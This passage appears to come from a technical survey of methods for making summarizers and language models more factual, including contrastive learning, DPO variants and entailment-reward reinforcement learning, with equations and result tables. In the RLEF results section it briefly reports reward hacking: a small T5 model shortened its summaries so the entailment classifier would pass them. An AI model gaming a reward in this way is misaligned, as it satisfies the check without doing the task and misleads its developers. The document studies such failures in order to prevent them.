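| Regeneration from a name | Keep the text before the name and let a summarizer that has read the article write the rest | Found in Nottinghamshire, now at a wildlife centre |
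| Regeneration from a relation | Do the same from the start of a related phrase | Found at a former coal mine, now in care in Somerset |
| Low-confidence output | Keep a summarizer's own summary if it was unsure of a name or number | An injured golden owl, found in a coal mine in Lancashire |

Entity swaps take little compute and need no trained model, but they produce only intrinsic errors. The procedure also doesn't confirm that the new sentence is false. Bettisfield comes from the article, so the owl might have been found there. Mask-and-fill produces extrinsic errors, and Cao and Wang kept a filled-in name only if it was absent from both the article and the reference. But BART does not get the article as input, so the new content can be off topic and easy to recognize. Regeneration stays closer to the article, but it still begins with the reference's wording.

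The last method uses summaries that a summarizer generated by itself. It keeps a summary as a negative sample if the first token of any name or number had a probability below 0.21. Measured against the human annotations, this rule had an F1 score of 74.0 on XSum but only 40.5 on CNN/Daily Mail. Many of the negative samples on CNN/Daily Mail may therefore have contained no error.

### Why realistic errors teach more

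The model learns little from a crude error. If it already assigns "found dead in London" a very low probability, training it to reject that phrase won't change what it writes. Likewise, in the worked example, which uses similarity instead of probability, moving a distant negative further away lowers the loss less than moving a close one away.

Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, tested this directly with a CLIFF-style loss on long clinical, chemical and biomedical documents. They made 66 candidate summaries for each document, some correct and some corrupted, and compared rules for selecting two positives and two negatives from them. The "hard" rule chose the negatives that the fine-tuned model found most likely and the positives it found least likely, and the "easy" rule did the reverse. Averaged over the three datasets, hard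 selection raised a combined faithfulness score by 0.179 standard deviations, random selection by 0.128 and easy selection by 0.083.

The size of the effect varied a lot between datasets. In chemistry the gain was 0.215 for hard selection and 0.002 for easy selection, but on clinical notes the gains were nearly equal (0.174 and 0.177). On biomedical papers, random selection did slightly better than hard selection. Chemists who read abstracts for 25 papers found 1.90 errors per abstract after hard selection, down from 3.24 before contrastive training. They also ranked these abstracts as slightly less relevant.

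Huang and colleagues argue that edited references often don't reproduce the errors that language models make and cover too few kinds of error. Readers often prefer a language model's summary to the reference, so an edited reference poorly represents what the model would write, and the mix of errors varies by subject. More recent methods have the model produce the errors itself. *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025) switches off the attention heads (parts of the network that move information between positions in a text) that keep answers faithful to the supplied context, then uses the damaged model's answers as negative samples.

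### How well CLIFF worked

Cao and Wang compared CLIFF with plain cross-entropy and with unlikelihood training on the same negative samples. They also tested a version of CLIFF that uses other articles' summaries as negatives, which requires no constructed errors. These are some of the QuestEval scores, where higher is better:

| Training | BART, XSum | BART, CNN/DM | PEGASUS, XSum | PEGASUS, CNN/DM |
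|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 33.09 | 50.94 | 32.50 | 50.21 |
| Unlikelihood, mask-and-fill names | 33.21 | 51.01 | 33.04 | 51.11 |
| CLIFF, mask-and-fill names | 33.32 | 50.98 | 33.09 | 51.13 |
| Unlikelihood, low-confidence output | 32.01 | 50.82 | 31.66 | 50.92 |
| CLIFF, low-confidence output | 33.35 | 51.05 | 33.21 | 50.85 |
| CLIFF, other articles' summaries | 33.18 | 50.99 | 32.64 | 51.03 |

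Every gain is smaller than one point. CLIFF scored higher than unlikelihood training in 23 of 28 comparisons that used the same negatives, but often by very little. The clearer difference is that CLIFF never scored below plain cross-entropy. Unlikelihood training scored about a point below it on XSum with low-confidence summaries as negatives, perhaps because it also penalized all the correct words in those summaries.

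QuestEval also measures errors only roughly. Its correlation with the share of wrong words in a summary was −0.43 on XSum and −0.33 on CNN/Daily Mail, so the human evaluation is stronger evidence. Three judges read summaries of 100 articles from each dataset and compared four BART-based systems with the cross-entropy model. One of the four used no new training and instead picked the cross-entropy model's candidate summary that scored highest on FactCC, an early entailment checker. The figures are the percentages of summaries that the judges found more or less factually consistent than the cross-entropy summary. The rest were ties.

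| System | XSum: better | XSum: worse | CNN/DM: better | CNN/DM: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best candidate by FactCC | 23.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Unlikelihood, mask-and-fill names | 26.3 | 11.7 | 17.3 | 3.0 |
| CLIFF, other articles' summaries | 21.7 | 10.3 | 20.7 | 2.3 |
| CLIFF, low-confidence output | 31.3 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 2.3 |

On XSum, low-confidence summaries were clearly better negatives than summaries of unrelated articles. On CNN/Daily Mail they made no difference, which fits the weakness of the confidence rule there. The judges also found that the CLIFF models corrected the cross-entropy model's wrong names and numbers more often than the other systems did. Informativeness fell slightly on XSum, where judges rated the low-confidence version less informative than the cross-entropy summary in 13.0% of cases and more informative in 8.7%. On CNN/Daily Mail, they rated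 it more informative more often than less informative.

Wan and Bansal (2022) later reported less favorable results in *FactPEGASUS*. They applied CLIFF to a smaller version of BART and measured the share of sentences that an entailment-based checker flagged as wrong. CLIFF lowered this share from 60.7% to 53.1% on XSum but raised it from 45.8% to 57.4% on WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles.

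### FactPegasus and the problem of bad references

CLIFF treats the reference summary as correct. In XSum, most references contain unsupported details, so CLIFF often trains the model to favor one unfaithful summary over another. Wan and Bansal therefore corrected the references before training on them. Their program replaces an unsupported name with a similar name from the article. In one XSum summary, for example, it changes "Mikel Arteta" to "Arteta" because the article gives only the football coach's surname. If it finds no similar name, it deletes the unsupported name and the words that depend on it.

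FactPegasus also changes the contrast by using the article as the anchor instead of another summary. The model learns to place the corrected summary near the article and the false versions further away. Before fine-tuning, FactPegasus trains the model on ordinary web text to predict a missing sentence, chosen because it is important and because FactCC rates it as supported by the rest of the text. During fine-tuning, it adds the same missing-sentence marker to each article so that the new task resembles the earlier training.

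In a human evaluation of 100 XSum articles, annotators judged 39.7% of FactPegasus summaries to be factual, compared with 29.3% for CLIFF and 24.7% for BART. Most of the gain from fine-tuning came from the corrected references. The model with only the new pretraining had 59.3% of its sentences flagged as wrong. Adding only the contrastive loss reduced this to 57.6% with intrinsic errors as negatives and 59.1% with extrinsic ones, so the harder, intrinsic negatives again worked better. Adding only the corrected references reduced it to 39.0%, and the complete method reduced it to 38.7%.

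### Ranking the model's own summaries

Chern, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality of Abstractive Summarization via Contrastive Reward Learning*, did away with constructed errors. Their summarizer writes several different candidates for each article, and a checker ranks them from most to least factual. Training then brings the model's own preferences into line with this ranking. The model's score for a summary S of an article D is its log-probability adjusted for length:

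f(S) = Σₜ log p(sₜ | D, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) / |S|^α,

where |S| is the number of tokens and α is a constant. If the checker ranks candidate i above candidate j, the pair adds

max(0, f(Sⱼ) − f(Sᵢ) + (j − i) · λ)

to the loss, with λ usually set to 1. Suppose two neighboring candidates score −0.5 and −0.3, and the checker prefers the first. The loss is −0.3 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.2, and it reaches zero only when the first candidate's score is higher by at least 1. Candidates further apart in the ranking need a larger gap. As in CLIFF, cross-entropy on the reference continues alongside.

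The checker has to score many candidates, so Chern and colleagues chose two fast checkers. BARTScore uses the probability that a BART model assigns to the summary given the article. DAE checks whether the article supports each grammatical relation in the summary and reports the score of the least supported one. For comparison, they trained a third model the same way but ranked its candidates by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference. They trained each model on only 1,000 articles per dataset.

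An expert annotator then judged 100 summaries from CNN/Daily Mail and 200 from XSum, passing a summary only if the article contained everything in it. On CNN/Daily Mail, 76% of the ROUGE-trained model's summaries passed, compared with 99% for both the BARTScore and DAE models. On XSum, 38% passed for ROUGE, 51% for BARTScore and 50% for DAE. The three models differed only in how they ranked candidates, so the checkers probably caused the gain, although only one person judged the summaries. Word overlap with the references fell on both datasets. On XSum this is partly a good sign, since a faithful summary cannot match a reference's unsupported details. Relevance ratings fell slightly on CNN/Daily Mail, from 4.17 to about 4.0 out of 5, but not on XSum.

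### From representations to probabilities

CLIFF's contrastive term does not include the probability of writing a false summary, so a model could reduce the loss by changing its vectors and still write the same errors. Contrastive reward learning adjusts these probabilities directly, and most later work has done the same. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022) had already adjusted the probabilities of a model's own outputs according to how closely they resembled the reference, in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*. This improved quality in summarization, question answering and other tasks, with no sign that the benefit shrank in larger models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also compares the probabilities of whole responses.

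The lesson about realistic errors also seems to apply to preference learning, under some conditions. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) trained BART on pairs of its own XSum summaries, labeled by automatic checkers. The factuality score rose from 61.9 after ordinary fine-tuning to 86.6 with very similar pairs and 83.2 with less similar ones. The very similar pairs did better only when the method combined two checkers and removed pairs with inconsistent labels. With one of the checkers alone, the less similar pairs scored higher, at 80.7 against 71.4. A small difference between two summaries is useful only if the label correctly identifies the better one.

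Even the word "contrastive" now often refers to probabilities. *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026), for example, uses a contrastive loss that lowers the likelihood of a hallucinated answer while training the model first to abstain and then to give the correct answer where it can. The penalty has the same reversed cross-entropy form as gradient ascent, but it trains only soft prompts (learned vectors added to the input), and a second loss protects the model's general usefulness.

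Some recent methods still contrast representations. *SI-FACT* (2025) is probably the closest successor to CLIFF for text. It addresses cases where a model answers from memory instead of from the passage it was given. The method runs the passage, the question and an answer through the model and represents them by the last token's vector from the final layer. It uses the same type of loss as CLIFF to draw faithful answers together and push unfaithful ones away. *CARFT* (2025) applies a similar loss to chains of thought, but to improve reasoning, and *Ground What You See* (2026) uses one to reduce hallucination in models that process images.

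Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, contrast questions instead of answers. They ask the model each question ten times and call it known if at least seven answers are right, or unknown if at least seven are wrong. They average the model's internal vectors for each group and train part of a single layer to move the two groups further apart, without a cross-entropy loss. The trained model declined more of the questions it could not answer, which reduced hallucination by about 30% to 40% on short factual questions. With 640 training examples, it did at least as well as fine-tuning or DPO with 12,800. Accuracy on known questions stayed at about 95% on TriviaQA but fell from 91% to 85% on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity.

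## Training on pairs of more and less factual answers

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or sampling new responses during training. A checker can choose the more factual response in each pair, so the method needs no human labels. Most of this work deals with long answers generated from memory, such as biographies, but some researchers use the same loss for summaries and other text based on a source.

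### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It starts from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to maximize a reward minus a KL penalty. For the policy π that achieves this best, the reward of a response y to a prompt x must be

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x,

where π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. Every policy therefore implies a reward function, and DPO adjusts the policy until its implied rewards rank the pairs correctly. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another is σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The term that depends only on x is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Write Δ for log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], the amount by which training has changed a response's log-probability. The loss for a chosen and a rejected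 response is then

L = −log σ(β · [Δ_chosen − Δ_rejected]).

Before training both changes are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training has changed the log-probability of the chosen response by +2 and that of the rejected one by −3:

L = −log σ(0.1 · [2 − (−3)]) = −log σ(0.5) = −log 0.62 ≈ 0.47.

The chosen response is now about seven times as probable as before, and the rejected one is a twentieth as probable. But log-probability changes of −4 and −9 would give the same loss, because 0.1 · [−4 − (−9)] is also 0.5. In that case, the chosen response would become about 55 times less probable. The probability removed from both responses would go to other texts, which no checker has scored and which may be false.

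DPO is contrastive in the same sense as CLIFF. The loss can also be written as

L = −log [exp(βΔ_chosen) / (exp(βΔ_chosen) + exp(βΔ_rejected))],

which is CLIFF's loss for one partner and one negative sample, with Δ in place of cosine similarity and β in place of 1/τ. Both losses depend only on how far apart the good and bad examples are. Unlike CLIFF, plain DPO has no cross-entropy term to keep the correct text probable.

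### Choosing the pairs

Chen and colleagues describe a typical procedure in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*:

1. Sample ten responses to each prompt from the model.
2. Measure the factual precision of each response with VeriScore.
3. Among the 45 possible pairs, keep those whose precision differs by more than 0.1 and whose lengths differ by no more than 10%.
4. Take the remaining pair with the largest gap in precision, or drop the prompt if no pair remains.
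5. Train on these pairs with the DPO loss.

Most prompts yielded a pair, for a total of 3,700 pairs. The minimum gap in precision ensures that the two responses differ enough to teach the model something, and makes it less likely that a checker's error has reversed the label. To reduce such errors further, some methods keep a pair only if several checkers agree.

The length condition is needed because the more factual response is often shorter. Deleting a doubtful sentence raises precision and shortens the text. If most chosen responses are shorter, the model can reduce the loss by making all short answers more probable, regardless of what they claim. Chen and colleagues warn that models trained with DPO learn this pattern and produce much shorter answers. For example, a 300-word response with a precision of 0.80 should not be paired with a 200-word response with a precision of 0.95, because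 the model could learn to tell them apart by length. A 280-word response with a precision of 0.95 would be acceptable. Matching lengths removes only this shortcut, since two responses of equal length can still differ in how much useful information they contain.

### FactTune

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) introduced FactTune, which applies DPO to long answers. They trained on biographies of 296 people and answers to 900 questions about 150 medical conditions. They sampled ten responses to each biography prompt and six to each medical question, then used every pair with unequal factuality scores, regardless of length. This gave up to about 13,000 pairs for each task.

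Two methods were used to score the responses. FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia, while the other method needs no outside evidence. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama-1 7B answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one, so 15 answers of "cello" would give 0.75. This measures the model's confidence about the topic, but it doesn't compare the most common answer with the claim. A claim that Ma plays the flute would therefore also get 0.75.

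These are the results for Llama-2 7B on people and conditions that were not in the training data:

| Training | Biographies: correct claims | Wrong | Precision | Medical: correct claims | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2 | 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 | 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Ordinary RLHF (Llama-2-Chat) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 | 5.5 | 63.6% |
| FactTune, Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 | 3.5 | 78.3% |
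| FactTune, confidence scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 | 4.8 | 70.4% |

With Wikipedia scores, the model made fewer errors and stated more correct facts than after supervised fine-tuning, so training on pairs of unmatched length does not always make answers less informative. With confidence scores, it made fewer errors but stated slightly fewer correct facts.

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to label the training pairs and to measure the result, so they also hired people to check the answers of a Llama-1 model. By the checkers' count, precision rose from 58.2% to 84.6% on biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% on medical questions, so the gain was real, at least on these two narrow tasks. The style of the answers also changed. GPT-4 rated the FactTune answers as less conversational than the fine-tuned model's in 77.5% of 40 comparisons, and some biographies listed accurate facts out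 of chronological order.

### Facts the model does not know

FactTune's pairs consist entirely of the model's own responses. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that using more accurate answers from elsewhere as the chosen responses made the model less accurate. They trained Llama-2 7B to write biographies, using 500 people for training and 183 for testing. The model wrote some of the training biographies on its own and others with retrieved documents in its prompt, which made those much more accurate.

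| Llama-2 7B | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untrained, with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on retrieval-based biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, its own better and worse biographies | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-based chosen and its own rejected | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

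Training on the more accurate biographies produced a less accurate model, and the effect was far larger with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues attribute this to facts the model didn't already know. If a training biography gives the birthplace of an obscure actor, the model may learn little about that actor but still learn to state a birthplace even when it doesn't know one. DPO makes this worse by lowering the probability of the model's own, less specific answers. The experiment doesn't fully isolate unfamiliar facts as the cause, because retrieval-based biographies may also differ in style from the model's own, and DPO can learn any consistent difference between chosen and rejected texts.

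Two other studies reached similar conclusions. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that a model becomes more prone to hallucinate as it learns new facts in fine-tuning. Kang, Wallace and colleagues found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) that models tend to hallucinate on unfamiliar questions, and that the unfamiliar examples in the fine-tuning data shape how they respond. The researchers therefore trained models to abstain or give less detail on such questions.

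Pairs made from the model's own responses avoid most of this problem, since the chosen response contains only things the model was already likely to write. But training on them only makes the model better at choosing among answers it already gives, so if all ten samples give the wrong birthplace, no pair will correct the error.

### Treating questions of fact separately

An assistant also has to write stories, give advice and solve equations, and a factuality score is meaningless for many of these requests. FLAME therefore first asks a language model whether each prompt needs a factual answer. For example, "Please give me a brief history of coffee" needs one, but "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon" does not.

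The distinction affects both stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues keep the human-written answers to the 3,200 starting prompts, except for prompts that ask for facts. They replace each of those answers with ten sampled from the pretrained model, which is given five similar prompts with human answers as examples of the format. In the DPO stage, every prompt can supply a pair of responses ranked by how well they follow the instruction. Fact-seeking prompts also supply a pair of the most and least factually precise of several responses. FLAME drops this second pair if the two responses differ by more than 0.5 on the 1-to-5 scale for following instructions, so that the more factual response is not much less helpful.

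Lin and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2 70B. They measured helpfulness on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions for which GPT-4 picks the better of two responses. The win rates below are against the model in the first row, and the other columns are FActScore results.

| Training | Win rate | Biography | AlpacaFact | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning, ordinary pairs | 50.0% | 42.3 | 41.6 | 52.9 |
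| Standard fine-tuning, factuality pairs | 40.8% | 47.1 | 48.2 | 57.9 |
| Standard fine-tuning, both kinds of pair | 51.7% | 44.9 | 45.0 | 56.4 |
| FLAME fine-tuning, both kinds of pair | 51.2% | 47.9 | 48.7 | 58.9 |

Training on factuality pairs alone made the model more accurate but clearly less helpful. The full method was as accurate or slightly more accurate, without the loss of helpfulness. On biographies, wrong claims per response fell from 35.0 in the first row to 28.5, while correct claims rose from 24.6 to 25.9. The model tended to write less about obscure people.

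Much of the preserved helpfulness came from sorting the prompts. When Lin and colleagues made factuality pairs from all prompts, with standard fine-tuning, the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%, although biographies became slightly more accurate. They also tried classifying individual sentences so that the checker would skip phrases such as "Of course", but this lowered the biography score from 45.0 to 42.9, which they attribute to mistakes by the sentence classifier.

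### Labels for single answers and sentences

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, replaced pairs with a yes-or-no label for each response. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a method named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. With equal weights for good and bad examples, the loss is

- desirable response: 1 − σ(β · [Δ − z₀])
- undesirable response: 1 − σ(β · [z₀ − Δ])

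where Δ has the same meaning as in DPO and z₀ is the average KL divergence between the policy and the starting model. This average is the reference point against which KTO judges each change. Take β = 0.1 and z₀ = 1. A desirable response whose log-probability has risen by 2 has a loss of 0.48, and one whose log-probability has fallen by 4 has a loss of 0.62. KTO therefore penalizes a fall in the probability of a good response, even when a bad response has fallen further.

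Huang and Chen label a response desirable if its F1@100 is above 0.75, which splits their data about evenly. They then apply the same loss to each sentence, treating it as a response to the prompt plus all the earlier sentences. They label a sentence desirable only if the checker finds every claim in it supported. KTO suits sentence labels because it doesn't need pairs, and two long answers rarely contain sentences that correspond to each other.

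After three rounds of training, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters improved its F1@100 on LongFact from 61.7 to 86.5. Most of the gain came from longer answers, as the number of claims per response doubled from 67 to 135 while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. An F1@100 label favors long answers, just as a precision label favors short ones. Llama-3 8B, which already made 122 claims per response, gained more in precision (from 71.9% to 78.5%).

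In single-round tests on Gemma, removing the sentence labels lowered precision from 78.4% to 73.3%. Removing the general-purpose preference data that Huang and Chen mixed in lowered it to 65.7%, below the untrained model's precision, and the resulting model often repeated itself. Amatya and colleagues later only partly reproduced the FLAME and FactAlign results.

*Mask-DPO* (2025) uses finer labels to mask parts of each response during DPO, so that training does not reinforce a false sentence merely because it appears in the better answer. The measured gain depends on the checker. On questions like those in its training data, Mask-DPO scored 77.5% and FactTune 56.8% with ANAH-v2, but 25.6% and 22.7% with FActScore.

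### Correcting labels that favor false answers

The bias toward confident answers also affects existing preference datasets. An annotator may prefer a polished answer that names Sydney as the capital of Australia to a bare "Canberra". *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) introduces F-DPO, which repairs such data instead of collecting new pairs. F-DPO marks each response as factual or hallucinated and swaps the preference labels whenever the preferred response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual.

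F-DPO also changes the loss for pairs in which only the chosen response is factual:

L = −log σ(β · [Δ_chosen − Δ_rejected − λ]).

The margin λ is the gap that the model must exceed before the loss falls below 0.69. Chaduvula and colleagues set it to 100. If β were 0.1, as in the earlier example, the changes of +2 and −3 would then give a loss of about 9.5 instead of 0.47. Standard DPO pushes less on a pair as the gap grows, but with this margin the push stays almost constant until the gap approaches 100. The margin applies only to the gap, so the true answer can still lose probability.

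The training set had 45,000 pairs. It included factual answers that a language model had rewritten to contain two or three subtle errors. GPT-4o-mini assigned the factuality labels and scored the test answers from 0 to 10. The table shows the percentage of answers that scored below 5.

| Model | Untrained | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 |
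| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 |

Standard DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models, as expected given the bias in preference labels. F-DPO did better than standard DPO on every model, although Gemma-2-2B was still worse than before training. The margin contributed more than the swapped labels. For Qwen3-8B, swapping labels alone reduced the hallucination rate from 30.2% to 28.0%, using the margin alone reduced it to 15.0%, and combining them reduced it to 8.4%.

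These gains are hard to interpret because the same model labeled the training data and judged the results, both without outside evidence, although its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.8 on a sample. On AlpacaEval, F-DPO changed the hallucination rate by two percentage points at most. Qwen3-8B, which had improved most on the main test, hallucinated slightly more often (3.0%, up from 1.7%). The TruthfulQA results are more encouraging because this test of common misconceptions has fixed correct answers. F-DPO raised Qwen2.5-14B's multiple-choice accuracy from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

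### Constructed negatives for text with a source

When the model receives a source document, a developer can deliberately make the rejected response, as CLIFF did. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) uses the reference summary as the chosen response. A language model makes the rejected one by replacing names in the summary with false ones and then rewriting one or more sentences to add unsupported information. The rest stays close to the original in wording and style, because if the two summaries differed in style, the model being trained could learn the style and ignore the facts. Chen and colleagues match lengths for much the same reason.

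The amount of error in the rejected summaries affected faithfulness, measured as the share of statements that GPT-4o found supported. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, fine-tuning on the references alone gave a score of 0.73. DPO with only false names in the rejected summaries gave 0.71. Including a small amount of added content as well raised the score to 0.77, but a large amount gave 0.71 again. Using three rejected summaries for each chosen one also worked less well than using one.

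The advantage of DPO over supervised fine-tuning disappeared as the models grew. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO raised faithfulness from 0.84 to 0.86, but the two methods tied at 3 billion (0.93) and 7 billion (0.96). Larger models may already avoid the kinds of error that the constructed summaries contain, in which case training on these negatives would help little.

*RAC* (Kebir, Guigue and colleagues, 2026) produces more natural errors by mixing two models that write clarifying questions for a search system. If a user asks when *Family Guy* came out, the system might ask which season they mean, and it should mention only seasons that appear in the retrieved passages. One model learns to write such questions from the query and the passages, and a second learns from the query alone. To write an unfaithful question, the method picks each token from the second model with probability α and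 from the first otherwise.

The output is nearly faithful at a low α, but at a high α it can stop being a question. For a query about angular cheilitis, an inflammation at the corners of the mouth, α = 0.8 produced advice to use warm soapy water and "an old razor blade". Kebir and colleagues used 0.7 for their main results. The second model also needs training on the task. When they used the base model without this training, its output often didn't look like a clarifying question, and the resulting policy was less faithful.

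RAC gives equal weight to the DPO loss and to cross-entropy on the faithful question, which discourages the model from lowering the probability of both questions in a pair. Faithfulness scores (AlignScore) were higher than with supervised fine-tuning alone on all four datasets, but only by 1.1 to 2.6 points. On the two search datasets, GPT-4 judged about half of the comparisons to be ties and otherwise preferred the DPO version somewhat more often. On one of them, it preferred the DPO version in 28.9% of all comparisons and the version without DPO in 20.6%.

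### When pairs go out of date

In its basic form, DPO uses pairs that the developer collects once, before training. These pairs contain the starting model's mistakes. As the model changes, it stops making some of those mistakes and may begin to make others that the data doesn't cover. Amatya and colleagues note this weakness in FLAME, whose pairs stay fixed throughout training.

FactAlign reduces the problem by sampling and scoring new responses before each round. Three rounds gave an F1@100 of 86.5, compared with 77.1 for one. Each round also used new prompts, so fresh responses may not account for the whole difference. But Huang and Chen found that several passes over the same data made the results worse, and concluded that the data was stale after one pass. Online reinforcement learning, which Chen and colleagues compare against a DPO baseline, goes further by sampling new responses throughout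 training.

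## Reinforcement learning when there is a source document

When the model receives a source document, an entailment classifier can score its responses quickly enough for reinforcement learning. In 2023 Roit and colleagues used such a classifier's scores as the reward for news summaries and named the method RLEF (reinforcement learning with entailment feedback). Methods from 2026 apply the same idea to models that reason before they answer, whose reasoning can contain errors even when the answer is right.

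### How RLEF works

RLEF begins with a summarizer that has already learned from article–summary pairs by ordinary fine-tuning. The policy starts as a copy of this model, and another copy stays fixed as the reference point for the KL penalty. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The policy samples a summary of an article.
2. The entailment classifier reads the article and the finished summary. The log-probability of entailment becomes the reward at the summary's last token.
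3. The KL term lowers the reward if the policy now gives this summary a higher probability than the original summarizer does.
4. The policy raises or lowers the probability of the summary's tokens, depending on whether the total reward was better or worse than expected.

For an article x and a summary y, the total reward is

R = (1 − α) · log p(entailed) − α · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the policy, π₀ is the original summarizer and α sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose that α is 0.1, the classifier gives a summary a 0.9 probability of entailment, and the policy has made that summary four times as probable as it was. The reward is 0.9 · (−0.105) − 0.1 · 1.386, or about −0.23. A summary with an entailment probability of 0.01 and an unchanged probability under the policy gets 0.9 · (−4.605), or about −4.14.

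The expectation in step 4 comes from a value network, which is another copy of the summarizer, except that its last layer outputs one number, the predicted total reward. If it predicted −2, the first summary did better than expected and the second did worse. The value network updates its prediction after every token, which helps locate an error even though the reward arrives only at the end. If the prediction drops sharply when the policy writes an invented name, that name and the words leading up to it become less likely, but the drop does not count against the words after it. Bad predictions would mislead the policy, so Roit and colleagues trained only the value network for the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps.

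### Results on XSum

Roit and colleagues trained two versions of T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters. The weakly regularized version used α = 0.1 and a sampling temperature of 1. The strongly regularized version used α = 0.2 and a temperature of 0.3, which makes the samples less varied. The last three rows of the table give the percentage of favorable human ratings for summaries of 100 articles. Three raters judged each summary.

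| | Supervised | Filtered data | Control phrases | RLEF, strong | RLEF, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, by the classifier (%) | 63.9 | 74.5 | 71.6 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
| Q² | 41.1 | 43.0 | 43.3 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| ROUGE-2 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 22.7 | 22.4 | 20.0 |
| Length | 21.7 | 20.7 | 20.9 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Attribution (article supports everything) | 27.3 | 31.3 | – | 39.0 | 56.6 |
| Salience (captures the main idea) | 61.6 | 61.3 | – | 70.6 | 78.0 |
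| Conciseness (no extra details) | 35.0 | 34.3 | – | 45.3 | 61.0 |

With weak regularization, the share of fully supported summaries doubled, according to raters. Q², which was not part of the reward, also rose. ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences shared with the reference summary, fell. This is not necessarily a loss, because many XSum references are unfaithful.

The gains in salience and conciseness surprised Roit and colleagues because the reward measures neither. Shorter summaries have less room for extra details, which probably explains much of the gain in conciseness. A serious error can hide an article's main idea, so removing errors may have improved salience.

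To see what the policy had learned, Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict changed during the strongly regularized training run, nearly always for the better. In 27 cases the policy had dropped a detail, such as the offense for which two people had been arrested. In 13 it had used a broader description, for example by saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". In 16 it had changed the claim itself.

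The classifier passed 94.7% of the weakly regularized summaries, but raters found only 56.6% fully supported. Roit and colleagues inspected 39 summaries that most raters had rejected and found small additions, such as names, numbers or job titles, in 28 of them. One called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which was true but not in the article. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it relied on facts learned in training, and RLEF cannot correct errors that its classifier misses.

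Smaller models were less stable. With the same settings, models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters kept their summaries at about the same length, but T5-Base, with 220 million, began writing summaries half as long as the references. This is reward hacking, because the source document easily entails a summary that says very little.

Roit and colleagues also compared RLEF on T5-Base with CLIFF, the contrastive method. Raters found 38.3% of the strongly regularized RLEF summaries fully supported, versus 28.3% for CLIFF. On automatic measures, the weakly regularized version had more entailed summaries than CLIFF (79.9% versus 68.2%) but a much lower ROUGE-2 (16.5 versus 23.3). The two methods started from different models, though. Cao and Wang built CLIFF on BART and PEGASUS, and T5-Base scored only 17.8 on ROUGE-2 before any reinforcement learning. The comparison favors RLEF on faithfulness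 but does not isolate the effect of the training objective.

### Why the same classifier helped less in supervised training

The "filtered data" and "control phrases" models used the same classifier as RLEF. For the filtered data model, Roit and colleagues discarded the training summaries that the classifier rejected. For the control phrases model, they kept every example but put a phrase before each article stating whether its summary had passed. At test time they always supplied the phrase for a passing summary. Both methods raised the classifier's scores for the generated summaries by 8 to 11 points, while RLEF raised them by 19 to 31.

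This is probably because the supervised methods use the classifier only to sort summaries written by journalists. The model gets no feedback on whether the source document supports its own sentences. If it tends to invent first names, filtering removes some of the examples that encourage this but does not penalize the model when it invents one. RLEF samples the model's own summaries, so it penalizes the errors the model makes.

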